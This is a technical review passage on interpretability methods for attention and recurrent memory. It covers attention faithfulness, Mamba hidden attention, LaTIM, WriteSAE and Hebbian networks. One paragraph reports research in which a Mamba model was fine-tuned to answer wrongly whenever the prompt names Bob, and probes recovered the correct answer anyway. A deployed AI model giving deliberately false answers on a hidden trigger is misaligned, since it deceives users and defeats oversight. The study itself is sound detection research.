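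| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights were useful even to a network with a different design, so they were not arbitrary. The alternative weights were much less useful, except on anaemia records, but this doesn't show that they misrepresented the network that produced them. On the film reviews, the LSTM trained to differ still scored 0.905 itself, and its reads combined the hidden states in proportion to its weights. Those weights were a poor guide to the words, probably because the hidden states contained information from many words.

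### What later work settled

Neither side's experiments show that attention weights are always misleading or always reliable. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises Wiegreffe and Pinter as concluding that the weights are not the one true account of a prediction, but that the experiments don't rule them out as an explanation. Part of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what the network did. Alternative weights are a problem mainly for claims of faithfulness.

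How much the weights can change also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method to question answering and to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The method did not produce alternative weights. These tasks are closer to memory lookup than sentiment classification is, but failing to find alternative weights doesn't prove that none exist.

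Similar weights can also accompany different behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the models were most likely to use the word anyway, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when they used it and 0.012 when they avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages don't show whether the instruction worked, but they cover many attention heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

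### A small weight on a long value

Even within a single read, the item with the largest weight may not contribute the most. Suppose a softmax read gives a weight of 0.9 to the value (0.1, 0) and 0.1 to the value (0, 5). Multiplying each value by its weight gives contributions of (0.09, 0) and (0, 0.5). The second contribution is more than five times as long as the first, although its weight is one ninth as large.

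The obvious correction is to measure the length of each value vector multiplied by its attention weight. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) credit this method to Kobayashi and colleagues, who published it for transformers in 2020. A later version also accounts for the matrices that the layer applies after the read and the original input that it adds back to its output.

Length ignores direction, however, so two long contributions can both score highly even if they cancel each other. Another measure, ALTI, credits each item with the amount by which subtracting its contribution shrinks the output, or with zero if the output doesn't shrink. The output's size is the sum of the absolute values of its components, and the credits are scaled to add up to 100 percent. The table applies both measures to three contributions that add up to (0.1, 0.5).

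| Contribution | Length | Credit from ALTI |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0% |
| (−2.9, 0) | 2.9 | 0% |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 100% |

ALTI gives all the credit to the third item because the first two nearly cancel. Yet removing the first item alone would change the output from (0.1, 0.5) to (−2.9, 0.5). Length better predicts the effect of removing one item, while ALTI better describes which contributions remain in the total after cancellation. Neither measure shows whether later layers respond to the component that changed.

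### Attention maps for Mamba

Mamba doesn't compute attention weights, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived them by unrolling its recurrence in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Because the original Mamba applies separate decay rates to each channel (one component of the vectors it processes), each channel has its own map of these weights. A small vision version has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. That is too many maps to inspect one by one, so Ali and colleagues average them over the channels.

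Attention rollout, a transformer method adapted for Mamba, follows information across layers. It adds 1 to each position's weight on itself, to represent the input that the layer passes on unchanged, and then multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers. If position 7 reads from position 3 in one layer and the final position reads from position 7 in the next, the product links the final position to position 3. Another method, Mamba-Attribution, multiplies the averaged weights by gradients for the predicted class and keeps only the positive results. These gradients include the effect of the layer's output gate, which the weights leave out.

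Ali and colleagues tested the maps by blacking out parts of photographs and measuring how accurately the model still classified them. If a map is faithful, removing the most relevant parts first should lower accuracy quickly, and removing the least relevant first should lower it slowly. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in percent.

| Map | Mamba, most relevant first | Mamba, least relevant first | Transformer, most relevant first | Transformer, least relevant first |
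|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights averaged over layers | 17.3 | 34.0 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 | 20.6 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 39.6 | 15.4 | 48.1 |

A random order would on average give the same area in both directions, so all six maps contain some information about what the models need. For Mamba, the gap between the two areas is about 23 points with either rollout or attribution, compared with 17 for the plain weights. But a map that always ranked the centre of the image first might also produce a gap, because the subject of a photograph tends to be near the centre. Mamba's weights do depend on position, since parts of the image near the token used for classification had more influence when averaged over the whole test set. Repeating the test with a map from a different photograph would show how much of the gap comes from position alone.

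In a second test, Ali and colleagues compared the maps with outlines of the objects in the photographs. Mamba's rollout map classified 71.0 percent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 66.8 percent for the transformer's. This is evidence only that the maps look plausible, because a model might recognise a boat partly by the water around it. They also tested the attribution method by replacing words in film reviews with an "unknown" token. The method performed about as well on Mamba as its transformer counterpart did on BERT, a transformer language model.

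### Following each token through the layer

In Mamba, a short convolution and a SiLU activation change the tokens before they reach the recurrence, so the hidden attention weights multiply these changed inputs rather than the original tokens. After the read, the output gate rescales the result. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) lists the activation, the recurrence and the gate as parts of Mamba that limit attention-based explanations.

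Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, splits the layer's output into one vector per input token. To do this, it separates the tokens inside the convolution, passes each part through the activation, applies the hidden attention weights, and multiplies the results by the output gate and the final matrix. For each token, it reports the length of its vector, its ALTI credit, or its direct effect on the predicted word's score.

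SiLU makes this difficult because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. If two tokens contribute 2 and −2 to the convolution, the sum is 0 and SiLU returns 0. Applied separately, it returns about 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. LaTIM applies SiLU to each part despite this error. Pitorro and Treviso also tried simpler approximations of SiLU, but these gave larger errors.

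The first test of LaTIM used a task with a known answer. Small Mamba models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so a good map should link each copied token to its source. Links to the positions next to the source also counted as correct. For Mamba-2, average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the links, rose from 0.49 with hidden attention to 0.86 with LaTIM's vector lengths. For the original Mamba, it rose from 0.36 to only 0.41 with vector lengths and to 0.47 with the ALTI version of LaTIM.

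The second test used German-to-English translations in which people had linked the matching words by hand. Depending on the model, the best layer's error rate was 0.44 to 0.52 for LaTIM's vector lengths and 0.84 to 0.85 for hidden attention. Combining the layers into one map gave worse results than LaTIM's best layer. Like the object outlines, these links show what a person would expect the model to use, which may not be what it used.

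LaTIM's approximation error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. To eliminate this error, Pitorro and Treviso removed SiLU at this point in the network, then trained the model further. Translation quality hardly changed. The error rate for word links, this time measured against links from an automatic alignment tool, fell only from 0.47 to 0.46. The approximation may do little harm, or this comparison may not be sensitive enough to detect the harm.

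### What the maps leave out

Even an exact split holds the weights fixed, so it leaves out a token's influence on the gates and keys that set other tokens' weights.

Averaging over channels can also hide an item. If an item has a weight of 0.9 in half the channels and −0.9 in the other half, the average is zero, although the item changes every channel. Ali and colleagues use absolute values in their plots of single maps, but absolute values exaggerate items whose effects cancel, like the repeated pair in the delta-rule example. Plotting separate totals for positive and negative weights would make both cases visible.

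Mixing in earlier layers is harder to correct for. Rollout tracks it only approximately because the averaged weights don't record which part of a vector each channel carries. If position 7 holds a name from position 3 and a date from position 5, a later layer may read only the name, but rollout would still credit both positions according to their weights in the earlier layer.

### Attention over the training data

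An attention map can also be computed for weights that stay fixed after training, with the entire training history as the memory. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) used this map in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* to examine which training examples a prediction draws on. The underlying mathematics comes from 1964 work on perceptrons, an early type of neural network.

Consider a linear layer that starts with the weight matrix W₀. For each training input xₜ, gradient descent adds the outer product of an error signal eₜ and the input. The error signal is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. After T inputs, the weights and the output for a new input x are

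W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

Wx = W₀x + (x₁·x) e₁ + (x₂·x) e₂ + … + (x_T·x) e_T

The layer's output is therefore the output its initial weights would give, plus unnormalised attention over all its training inputs. The training inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values and the new input is the query. If the new input is at right angles to every training input, training has no effect on the layer's output for that input.

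Irie and colleagues recorded every input to each layer of a small network while it learned to recognise handwritten digits. The network had three linear layers and reached 97 percent accuracy after 384,000 training inputs, counting repeats. For a test image of a 6, many of the largest attention weights belonged to other 6s, but some 0s had weights at least as large. One 0 often appeared among the top three matches, presumably because it overlapped with many other digits.

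Adding up the weights for each digit gave a clearer pattern. When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total matched its answer 75.1 percent of the time in the first layer and 84.7 percent in the last. When the network was wrong, the figures were 49.5 and 60.1 percent. But in the first layer, the keys and queries are the images themselves, so the weights would be the same whatever the network had learned. The 75.1 percent agreement is therefore weak evidence of which examples the network used, and agreement in the last layer was only about ten points higher.

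How much a training image contributes also depends on its error signal. If the network already classified the image almost perfectly, the error signal was close to zero, and the image contributed almost nothing however large its weight. Irie and colleagues tried multiplying the weights by the length of the error signal but found no consistent pattern. They suggest this is because length ignores the signs of the error signal's components, which determine whether an example raises or lowers the score for a class.

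They also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, which reduced its accuracy on digits from 97 to 45 percent. The network classified one handwritten 1 as a 3. For that image, the largest total weight in the last layer went to dresses, which had the label 3 in the clothing data. As in the similar experiment by Gershman and colleagues, the information about digits was still there, and removing all the clothing terms from the sum would exactly restore the network trained only on digits.

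For text, Irie and colleagues trained small LSTM language models and looked up the passages with the largest weights. One query came from a sentence about a warship that began "Her principal role". The top three matches were about other warships, at the words "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary". A similar sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. In a model that read Aesop's fables one character at a time, some matches depended on spelling. The "d" in "a little distance" matched the "d" in "a single day", "a single dog" and "a single drop". These examples suggest that the keys capture topic, grammar and spelling, but Irie and colleagues did not test whether removing the passages would change the prediction.

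They note that the method works only if someone records the inputs during training or can repeat the training exactly. For one layer of GPT-3, a language model trained on 300 billion tokens, they estimate that the record would take up 14 petabytes. The weights also show only which examples the layer combines, not how later layers turn the combination into an answer.

### Turning a map into evidence

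A weight map suggests which items to test. The simplest test is to delete an item from the memory and measure the change in the network's output. In a softmax read, the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. Deleting an item with weight a and value v changes the read by

a/(1 − a) × (read − v)

Deleting an item has no effect on the read if the item's value equals the current read, however large its weight. If two items have the value 10 and share all the weight, deleting either one leaves the read at 10. To find out whether the network relied on the pair, a researcher has to delete both. Deleting a word from the input text is a different test, because it also changes every hidden state that contained information about the word.

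Replacing a stored value is a more specific test than deleting it. If the network answers 9 because it retrieved a stored 9, replacing that value with the one for 4 should change the answer to 4. That switch would show that the answer followed the stored content, whereas a deletion may lower the probability of 9 merely by disrupting the network. The keys should stay the same so that the read selects the same item as before. Such tests are harder when the memory is a recurrent state in which all the items share the same numbers.

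Both tests need a comparison with random items. If deleting the item with the largest weight lowers the probability of the answer by 0.05, but deleting a random item lowers it by 0.04 on average, the large weight has added little information. The random items should resemble the tested item in age and value length, since either can affect the result. What replaces a deleted item also matters. Ali and colleagues suggest blurring parts of an image instead of blacking them out, because Mamba may be especially sensitive to black patches.

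A study that claims a new component directs attention to the right items also needs a comparison with the component switched off. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) added information from a graph of concepts to a small language model's attention. Pairs of tokens linked to relevant concepts received 2.758 times as much attention as pairs linked to distractors, but this wasn't evidence that the addition worked, because the ratio was 2.759 with it switched off. The model's answers were also the same either way.

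## How can the contents of a weight memory be decoded and tested?

Every entry in a weight memory's matrix mixes parts of many stored items, so an observer cannot examine the items one at a time by reading individual rows.

The entries of the memory matrix don't have fixed meanings, because rotating all keys and queries together can change the entries without changing the outputs. Nazari and Rusch prove that the outputs of DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet stay the same under such a rotation. The same is true of the plain additive memory in the earlier example, which stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and −5 under (0.6, 0.8). Its matrix is the single row (7, −4). If all keys and queries make a quarter turn, the row becomes (4, 7), but the queries for the first and second items still return 7 and 1.

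To find out what a weight matrix holds, researchers have to read from it, split it into parts, or change it and observe how the output changes. Changing it gives the strongest evidence.

### Reading with a chosen key

The simplest method is to multiply the matrix by a key and examine the resulting vector. An observer can record the key that a layer computes for a word, then use it as a query later in the text. The result is what the layer would read if it formed that query, but the layer may never form it. The result also includes interference, which is why the second key in the example returns 1 instead of −5.

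Trained language models suffer serious interference because their keys overlap so much. In *SinkState*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the keys, values and queries of the recurrent layers in three hybrid models. On text from books, a single direction accounted for 39 to 74 percent of these vectors' total squared length in most cases. If half of each key's squared length lies along a shared direction, two otherwise unrelated keys have a dot product of 0.5 or −0.5. After reading the memory with an item's key, an observer should therefore also try the keys of words that never appeared in the text. If those return nearly the same vector, the first result is not evidence that the memory holds the item.

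### Splitting the matrix into components

Singular value decomposition doesn't require a key. It writes a matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered by size, in which the key vectors are all at right angles to one another, and so are the value vectors. Each component has the same form as a single write, but it isn't necessarily a stored item.

This interpretation is wrong when keys overlap. Suppose a memory holds the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The larger component has the key (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the two stored keys, and returns an equal mixture of both values. The smaller component has the key (0.45, −0.89) and returns the difference between the values. Neither component matches an item the network stored. The decomposition recovers the original items only if their keys are at right angles to each other, their values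 are also at right angles, and no two items have the same strength.

In trained models, the largest components may carry little information about the text. Jiang and colleagues found that 2 to 15 components, out of as many as 128, accounted for 99 percent of a state. The directions that dominated the keys, values and queries in the first 1,000 tokens still captured 71 to 88 percent of these vectors after 64,000 tokens. The concentration was even stronger when the input was random tokens instead of books. The largest components therefore seem to reflect directions that the model uses regardless of the input. Wan and colleagues' compression tests suggest that the smaller components can still matter for recall.

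### Training a probe

A probe is a decoder that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activity or state. It can find information spread over many entries, but it may also fit accidental patterns. A linear probe on a 128-by-128 matrix has 16,384 weights, far more than the number of examples in many experiments. A smaller probe, with the same form as a memory read, multiplies the matrix by a learned query and takes the dot product of the result with a second learned vector, so it needs only 256 weights. Either kind of probe must be compared with one trained on shuffled labels.

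Even a reliable probe shows only that information is present. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, fine-tuned a Mamba model to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained the name Bob and correctly when it contained Alice. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. Logistic regression, the best-known method, averaged 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 across eleven tasks. A similar transformer scored 0.69.

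On many of these tasks, then, the model carried information about the right answer even though it had been trained to give a wrong one. These probes used the residual stream, the vector that each layer receives, modifies and passes on. Paulo and colleagues left the recurrent state to future work, and *Beyond State Capacity* later probed it directly.

### Deleting a write

Deletion tests whether the output depends on something in the memory. In plain linear attention, subtracting an item's outer product removes the item exactly. Under the delta rule, this subtraction does not fully undo the write, because the write also erased old content. In the earlier example where the value 4 replaced 10 under the same key, subtracting only the new value's outer product leaves the memory returning 0 instead of 10. A change in the model's answer could then come from the loss of either value. To undo the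 write completely, the observer has to restore the matrix as it was before the write and repeat all the later updates.

Deletion can also make an important part look dispensable if another part compensates for its loss. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid language models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, they switched off the output of three consecutive Gated DeltaNet layers just before a softmax layer. The model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers retrieved the answer instead. But the first softmax layer's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative halved.

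### Replacing the state

Replacing the recurrent states of the same three layers gave a very different result. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts with the same list but questions about different keys. They stopped both runs just before the final token, copied the three layers' states from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. In 99 percent of the pairs, the model answered the first prompt's question. Copying the states of two earlier groups of layers had no effect.

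Because the lists were identical, the states differed only in what the model had taken from the question. The experiment therefore shows that the states identified the requested key, but not that they held the list. Zeng and colleagues also tested how much the softmax layer's query and keys each depend on the three recurrent layers. The softmax layer's preference for the right entry fell from 5.45 to 1.36 on a logarithmic scale when they computed the query without the recurrent layers, but only to 4.80 when they computed the keys without them. In this model, the recurrent layers mainly help to form the query, and softmax attention does the lookup.

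Replacement can still miss an effect if too few outputs are replaced at once. Copying the output of any one of the three layers never changed the model's answer, but copying all three together changed it in 99 percent of cases. In the 27-billion-parameter version, replacing the outputs of one whole group of layers was not enough, and Zeng and colleagues had to replace those of five groups to redirect 98 percent of the answers.

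An observer can also replace the value of a single stored item in a recurrent state, as described for attention. The item's effective attention weight predicts how far the replacement should move the read. But the observer has to know which write to change and what it contains.

### Learning a dictionary of writes

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) tries to learn what the writes contain by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input as a weighted sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to activity vectors, interpreting each item from the texts that activate it. Those items are vectors, so they can't replace a write, which is a matrix. Young makes each item an outer product of two vectors, the same shape as one Gated DeltaNet write. Each item therefore has 256 adjustable numbers, compared with 16,384 for an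 unrestricted matrix.

Young trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 items for each of several memory matrices in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The dictionaries learned from the states that accumulated in the matrices as the model read 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, not from individual writes. In the matrix that Young studied most closely, only 316 of the 2,048 items were active on separate validation texts. One was active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another at pieces of names that the text had just introduced.

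For the replacement test, Young chose positions where the dictionary was active and replaced the model's own write with the most active item, scaled by its activation. The model then continued normally. For comparison, one run inserted nothing and another inserted a random item of the same strength. The table gives the median change in the model's next-token probabilities, measured as KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change.

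| Layer | Positions | Learned item | Write deleted | Random item | Learned item better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned item disturbed the output less than deletion did at 92.4 percent of the 4,851 positions. The layer 9 positions came from a selected pool of eight items, but broader tests gave similar results. The rate averaged 89.8 percent over 87 items from the same dictionary and 89.3 percent across 15 of the 16 memory matrices in layer 9. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, it was 88.1 percent over 2,500 positions.

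### What the replacement test measures

Doing better than deletion is a low standard. In the test with 87 items, replacement still typically changed the model's most likely next token about 40 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 70 percent for deletion. The deletion was also incomplete, as described above, because Young subtracted the new value's outer product but left the delta rule's erasure in place.

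A learned item also doesn't have to resemble the write it replaces. Young divided the 316 active items by their cosine similarity to the model's own writes. The 222 aligned items had a median similarity of 0.26, while the 94 unaligned items were close to zero. In the replacement test, aligned items did better than deletion 91.4 percent of the time and unaligned items 89.0 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. An item with almost no similarity to the missing write cannot restore much of it, so the test must partly measure something other than how well an item restores the write.

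A comparison with singular value decomposition supports this reading. Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the whole state, took the largest component of its reconstruction, and substituted it for the write. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, this substitute did better than deletion at 91.36 percent of positions, compared with 91.25 percent for the learned items. In an earlier, smaller test on Mamba-2, items shaped like writes did have an advantage, scoring 82.9 percent compared with 76.3 percent for the alternative.

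Measurements by Jiang and colleagues suggest one reason for the tie. In Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3-Nano, the largest component of the existing state already captured 18 to 65 percent of an incoming key or value. Inserting that component could restore what most writes have in common without restoring what made the missing write distinctive. A useful control would be to insert the model's own write from a different token, rescaled to the same size. If that also did better than deletion, a high success rate would not show that an item carries the right content.

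### Predicting the change in a token's score

Young also gives a formula for how an added item changes the model's score, or logit, for a particular next token. With the item's two vectors labelled by what they do, it is

change in logit ≈ (product of forget gates since the write) × (item's key · query) × (item's value · token's output embedding)

A token's output embedding is the vector that the model compares with its final activity to score the token. Suppose the item has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1), the later query is (0.5, 0.2), and the token's output embedding is (1, 3). If the forget gate is 0.98 for 20 steps, the product of the gates is 0.67. The dot product of the key and query is 0.5, and that of the value and embedding is 3, so the logit rises by 0.67 × 0.5 × 3, or about 1. A token with a probability of 1 percent would rise to about 2.7 percent.

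The notation in *WriteSAE* is inconsistent about which vector to multiply by the query. The printed update rule stores k vᵀ, with the key first, and each learned item has the form vᵢwᵢᵀ. The first vector, vᵢ, is therefore the key and should be multiplied by the query. But the formula multiplies the query by wᵢ and the output embedding by vᵢ, which would be correct only for a matrix stored with the value first. Both vectors have 128 numbers, so a program would run without error with either pairing. In the example, the wrong pairing gives 0.67 × 0.2 × 1, or about 0.13.

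The printed formula also leaves out the layer's output matrix, which the value has to pass through before the model can compare it with an output embedding, and it ignores later erasures by the delta rule. If a later write used the same key with a strength of 0.5, it would remove half of the added item, and the logit would rise by about 0.5 instead of 1.

Young reports that the formula explains 98 percent of the variation in the measured logit changes, with no fitted parameters. But according to the appendix, the formula's first factor was fitted by least squares, with one number for each combination of prompt, item and token. With so many fitted numbers, a close fit is weak evidence for the formula. A separate test used the formula to choose what to write at a single position. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6 percent of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted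 and measured sizes was only 0.16.

### Where the method fails

The replacement test gave chance-level results in several models. The table's alignment column gives the median cosine similarity between the more closely aligned group of items and the model's own writes.

| Model | Alignment with the model's writes | Learned item better than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.262 | 91.2% |
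| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.152 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.085 | No figure given |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 0.058 | 88.1% |

On the 4B model, the learned items did no better than deletion over 600 positions, even though its dictionary reconstructed the states with less error than the 0.8B model's dictionary did. Young concludes that learning to reconstruct a state is a different goal from learning to match its writes, and that larger models may need a training method aimed at the writes. An appendix lists a success rate above 89 percent across the whole Qwen range, which contradicts the 4B result.

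An item's similarity to a model's writes is a poor guide to whether it can replace one. DeltaNet is the clearest case of alignment without successful replacement. It had only six aligned items, which pointed in almost the same direction as the model's writes, but replacement succeeded no more often than chance. Young attributes this to the lack of a forget gate, which lets content from all earlier writes build up in the state. Mamba-2 had the lowest alignment in the table but a high success rate.

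Alignment also falls as the Qwen models get larger. Each figure comes from a single memory matrix, and the three matrices are in different layers, so model size may not be the only cause. The logit formula also fails outside the main setting. For Mamba-2 and the matrix tested in the 4B model, it predicted the changes slightly worse than guessing their average.

The individual items also depend on the training run. When Young retrained the dictionary from different random starting points, fewer than 1 percent of the items reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the sizes of the aligned and unaligned groups stayed roughly the same. A label such as "names the text has just introduced" therefore describes one item in one dictionary and is weak evidence that the model itself stores information in that unit.

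*WriteSAE* is a single-author preprint and appears to have no published independent replication. The code and trained dictionaries are public, so other researchers could repeat the main test and add the missing control.

### Writing a chosen item

Writing new content into a memory can give the strongest evidence, provided the researcher predicts its effect in advance. Young chose a target token, calculated the direction that should raise its logit, and wrote it at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes. When the model had initially ranked the target between 100th and 1,000th, the target appeared in all 300 of the 20-token continuations, compared with a third of them without the edit.

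The result is less general than this suggests. Tokens that initially ranked much lower never appeared, however large the write. The 300 trials used only 30 prompts and eight target tokens, so many were closely related. Young compared the edited model with the unedited one, but not with a model that received random writes of the same size. In 3,600 trials on Mamba-2, the same kind of edit did not change how often the target appeared.

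In a second experiment, on a 4B model, Young strengthened dictionary items that were most active at the ends of sentences. At five times their usual activity, the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. At ten times, it was 13.4, compared with 19.0 when Young strengthened random items by the same amount, so the effect depended on which items were strengthened. Similarly strengthening items for proper nouns, in another layer, did not change how many capitalised words the model produced.

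These edits show that content in a recurrent state can influence a model's output, but they don't test whether the model finds that content with a matching query. To test this, a researcher would write a new value under a chosen key, then ask the model one question that should retrieve it and others that should not. If the new value appeared in every answer, the edit would be influencing the output regardless of the question.

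### Do methods developed for transformers carry over?

Paulo and colleagues tested whether popular methods for interpreting transformers also work on the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV. One method was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activity. They calculated the vector as the average difference in activity between examples that showed a behaviour and examples that didn't. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Steering had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model.

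Researchers can also steer recurrent models by adding the average difference to the recurrent state, which changed the models' behaviour too. Combining the two kinds of steering had slightly more effect than using one alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. In one example, Paulo and colleagues steered RWKV's story about dogs by adding the difference between its states for "Use French" and "Write in English". They changed the state only once, at the last token before the answer, and the model told the story in French. With a transformer, researchers usually add the vector at every token the model generates, whereas a recurrent state carries a single change forward. The story is only an illustration and doesn't show how often this method works.

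The tuned lens, which trains a small conversion for each layer to turn the residual stream into a prediction of the next token, also worked on both recurrent models. As in transformers, the predictions improved from layer to layer. In Mamba's early layers, the lens mostly returned the input tokens, because Mamba uses the same matrix to represent its inputs and score its outputs. The lens shows how a prediction develops but doesn't separate the recurrent state's contribution from the current token's.

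Zeng and colleagues cite *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) as studies that located where recurrent models recall facts learned in training. Such facts are stored in the slow weights, so finding where a model recalls them doesn't show how it retrieves something it has just read.

Findings about one recurrent architecture may also apply to another. Zeng and colleagues replaced two groups of Mamba-2 layers in a Granite model with the group of Gated DeltaNet layers that forms the query in Qwen3.5-9B. They fitted linear maps to convert between the two models' activity vectors but left both models' weights unchanged. Granite then answered 94 percent of the questions about the list correctly. It answered none correctly when its own layers were removed without replacement, and 18 percent when the inserted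 layers' recurrence was switched off. The reverse swap worked much less well. A shortened Qwen model answered 46 percent of the questions correctly with the Granite layers inserted, 75 percent with its own layers, and 35 percent with neither.

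## What have learned Hebbian networks been found to do?

If a network is small enough, researchers can explain how it learns a whole task, as well as test single writes. Miconi and Kay (2025) did this in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* for a plastic recurrent network that learns the order of a list from pairs of items. They found that the network retrieves items missing from the current input and uses them to update its memory, not to make its current choice.

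### Learning an order from pairs

The list has a hidden order, with A ranked above B, B above C and so on. Each item is a random 15-bit string, and every episode uses new items. In each trial, the network sees two items, chooses one, and receives a signal of 1 if it chose the higher-ranked item and −1 otherwise. The first 20 trials use only neighbouring pairs, such as B and C, and the last ten use all pairs. To choose correctly between B and F, the network has to infer their order from the neighbouring pairs. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and people, monkeys, rodents, birds and insects can do it.

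The network has 200 units. Like the Backpropamine networks, it has a separate plasticity coefficient for each recurrent connection and generates a signal m(t) that controls its writes. The write rule allows for a running average of past activity, but training consistently settled on a version that uses only the two preceding steps:

P(t+1) ≈ P(t) + m(t) x(t−1) r(t−2)ᵀ

P is the matrix of plastic weights, r is the vector of unit activities, and x is the input to the units before the nonlinearity. Each trial has four steps.

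| Step | Event | What a write at this step links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two items appear | Nothing |
| 2 | The network chooses | Nothing |
| 3 | The reward signal arrives | Activity at step 1 to activity at step 2 |
| 4 | Delay | Activity at step 2 to activity at step 3 |

Miconi and Kay reset the activity before each trial but kept the plastic weights, P, for the whole episode, so everything the network remembers about the list has to be in P. The reset made the network easier to analyse, because without it, trained networks processed information from two successive trials at once.

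Gradient descent trained the slow weights over 30,000 episodes, in 30 separate runs. Two runs levelled off at a lower accuracy, but the others appear to have reached similar solutions. Most of the analysis uses one representative network. Like people and animals, this network was more accurate on pairs of items far apart in the list than on neighbouring pairs, although it had learned only from neighbouring pairs.

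The network could also link two lists, although its training had not explicitly required this. Miconi and Kay gave it ten trials on neighbouring pairs from A to D, ten on pairs from E to H, and four on D and E. It then correctly ordered most pairs across the two lists, including B and G. In a control, they replaced the four linking trials with a single trial on E and F. Accuracy then fell far below chance on pairs such as C and E, because C is low in its list and E is high in the other. The linking trials must therefore have changed how the network ranked C, even though C didn't appear in them.

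### From pairs to ranks

The analysis began with the network's activity at the moment of choice in trial 20, collected from 2,000 episodes. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component explained 27 percent of the variation and the second only 4 percent, according to an earlier version of the work by Miconi and Kay (2023), *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*. The first component also lined up almost exactly with the output weights that separate the two responses, so it served as a decision axis, with activity at one end leading to the choice of the first item and activity at the other end to the second.

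This showed where the choice was but not how the network reached it. The activity might have contained the rank of each item, and the output weights might have compared the two ranks. Miconi and Kay tried several kinds of decoder but could not reliably recover the rank of either item.

They then showed the network one item at a time. At step 1, the fixed input weights set the pattern of activity. At step 2, after one pass through the recurrent connections, the activity was a learned pattern that depended on the plastic weights. The learned patterns fell in order along the decision axis, from A at one end to H at the other.

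The input weights explain how the network gets from single items to pairs. The weights for the first item were nearly the opposite of those for the second (correlation about −0.9), so showing a pair subtracts one item's pattern from the other's. The recurrent connections approximately preserve this difference.

Suppose the learned positions of A to H along the axis are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Then B and F give 5 − (−3) = 8, while C and D give 3 − 1 = 2. Both results are positive, so the network chooses the first item in each pair. An error of 3 in the positions could reverse the second choice but not the first, which is why distant pairs are easier. The same arithmetic helps explain why the decoders failed. B and D give 4, and so do E and G, so a pair's position on the axis shows the difference in rank but not the two ranks.

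The subtraction in the input weights is not essential. The networks performed about as well when Miconi and Kay kept those weights at their random starting values throughout training.

### An update to items that are absent

Miconi and Kay next examined how each item reaches its position. They selected episodes in which D and E first appeared together in trial 20. Until then, D had always been the lowest item in its part of the list and E the highest in its own, so the network always chose wrongly in that trial. At each step of the trial, they froze the plastic weights, showed the network each item alone, and measured the item's position on the decision axis.

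At step 3, only D and E moved, and only slightly. At step 4, D and E moved further, and C and F, which weren't in the trial, also moved. C and D moved up the axis, while E and F moved down.

This result is surprising because a write at step 4 links the activity at step 2 to the activity at step 3, but the items appear only at step 1. The reset rules out activity left over from earlier trials. For the write to change C's position, the activity at step 2 must therefore have contained something specific to C.

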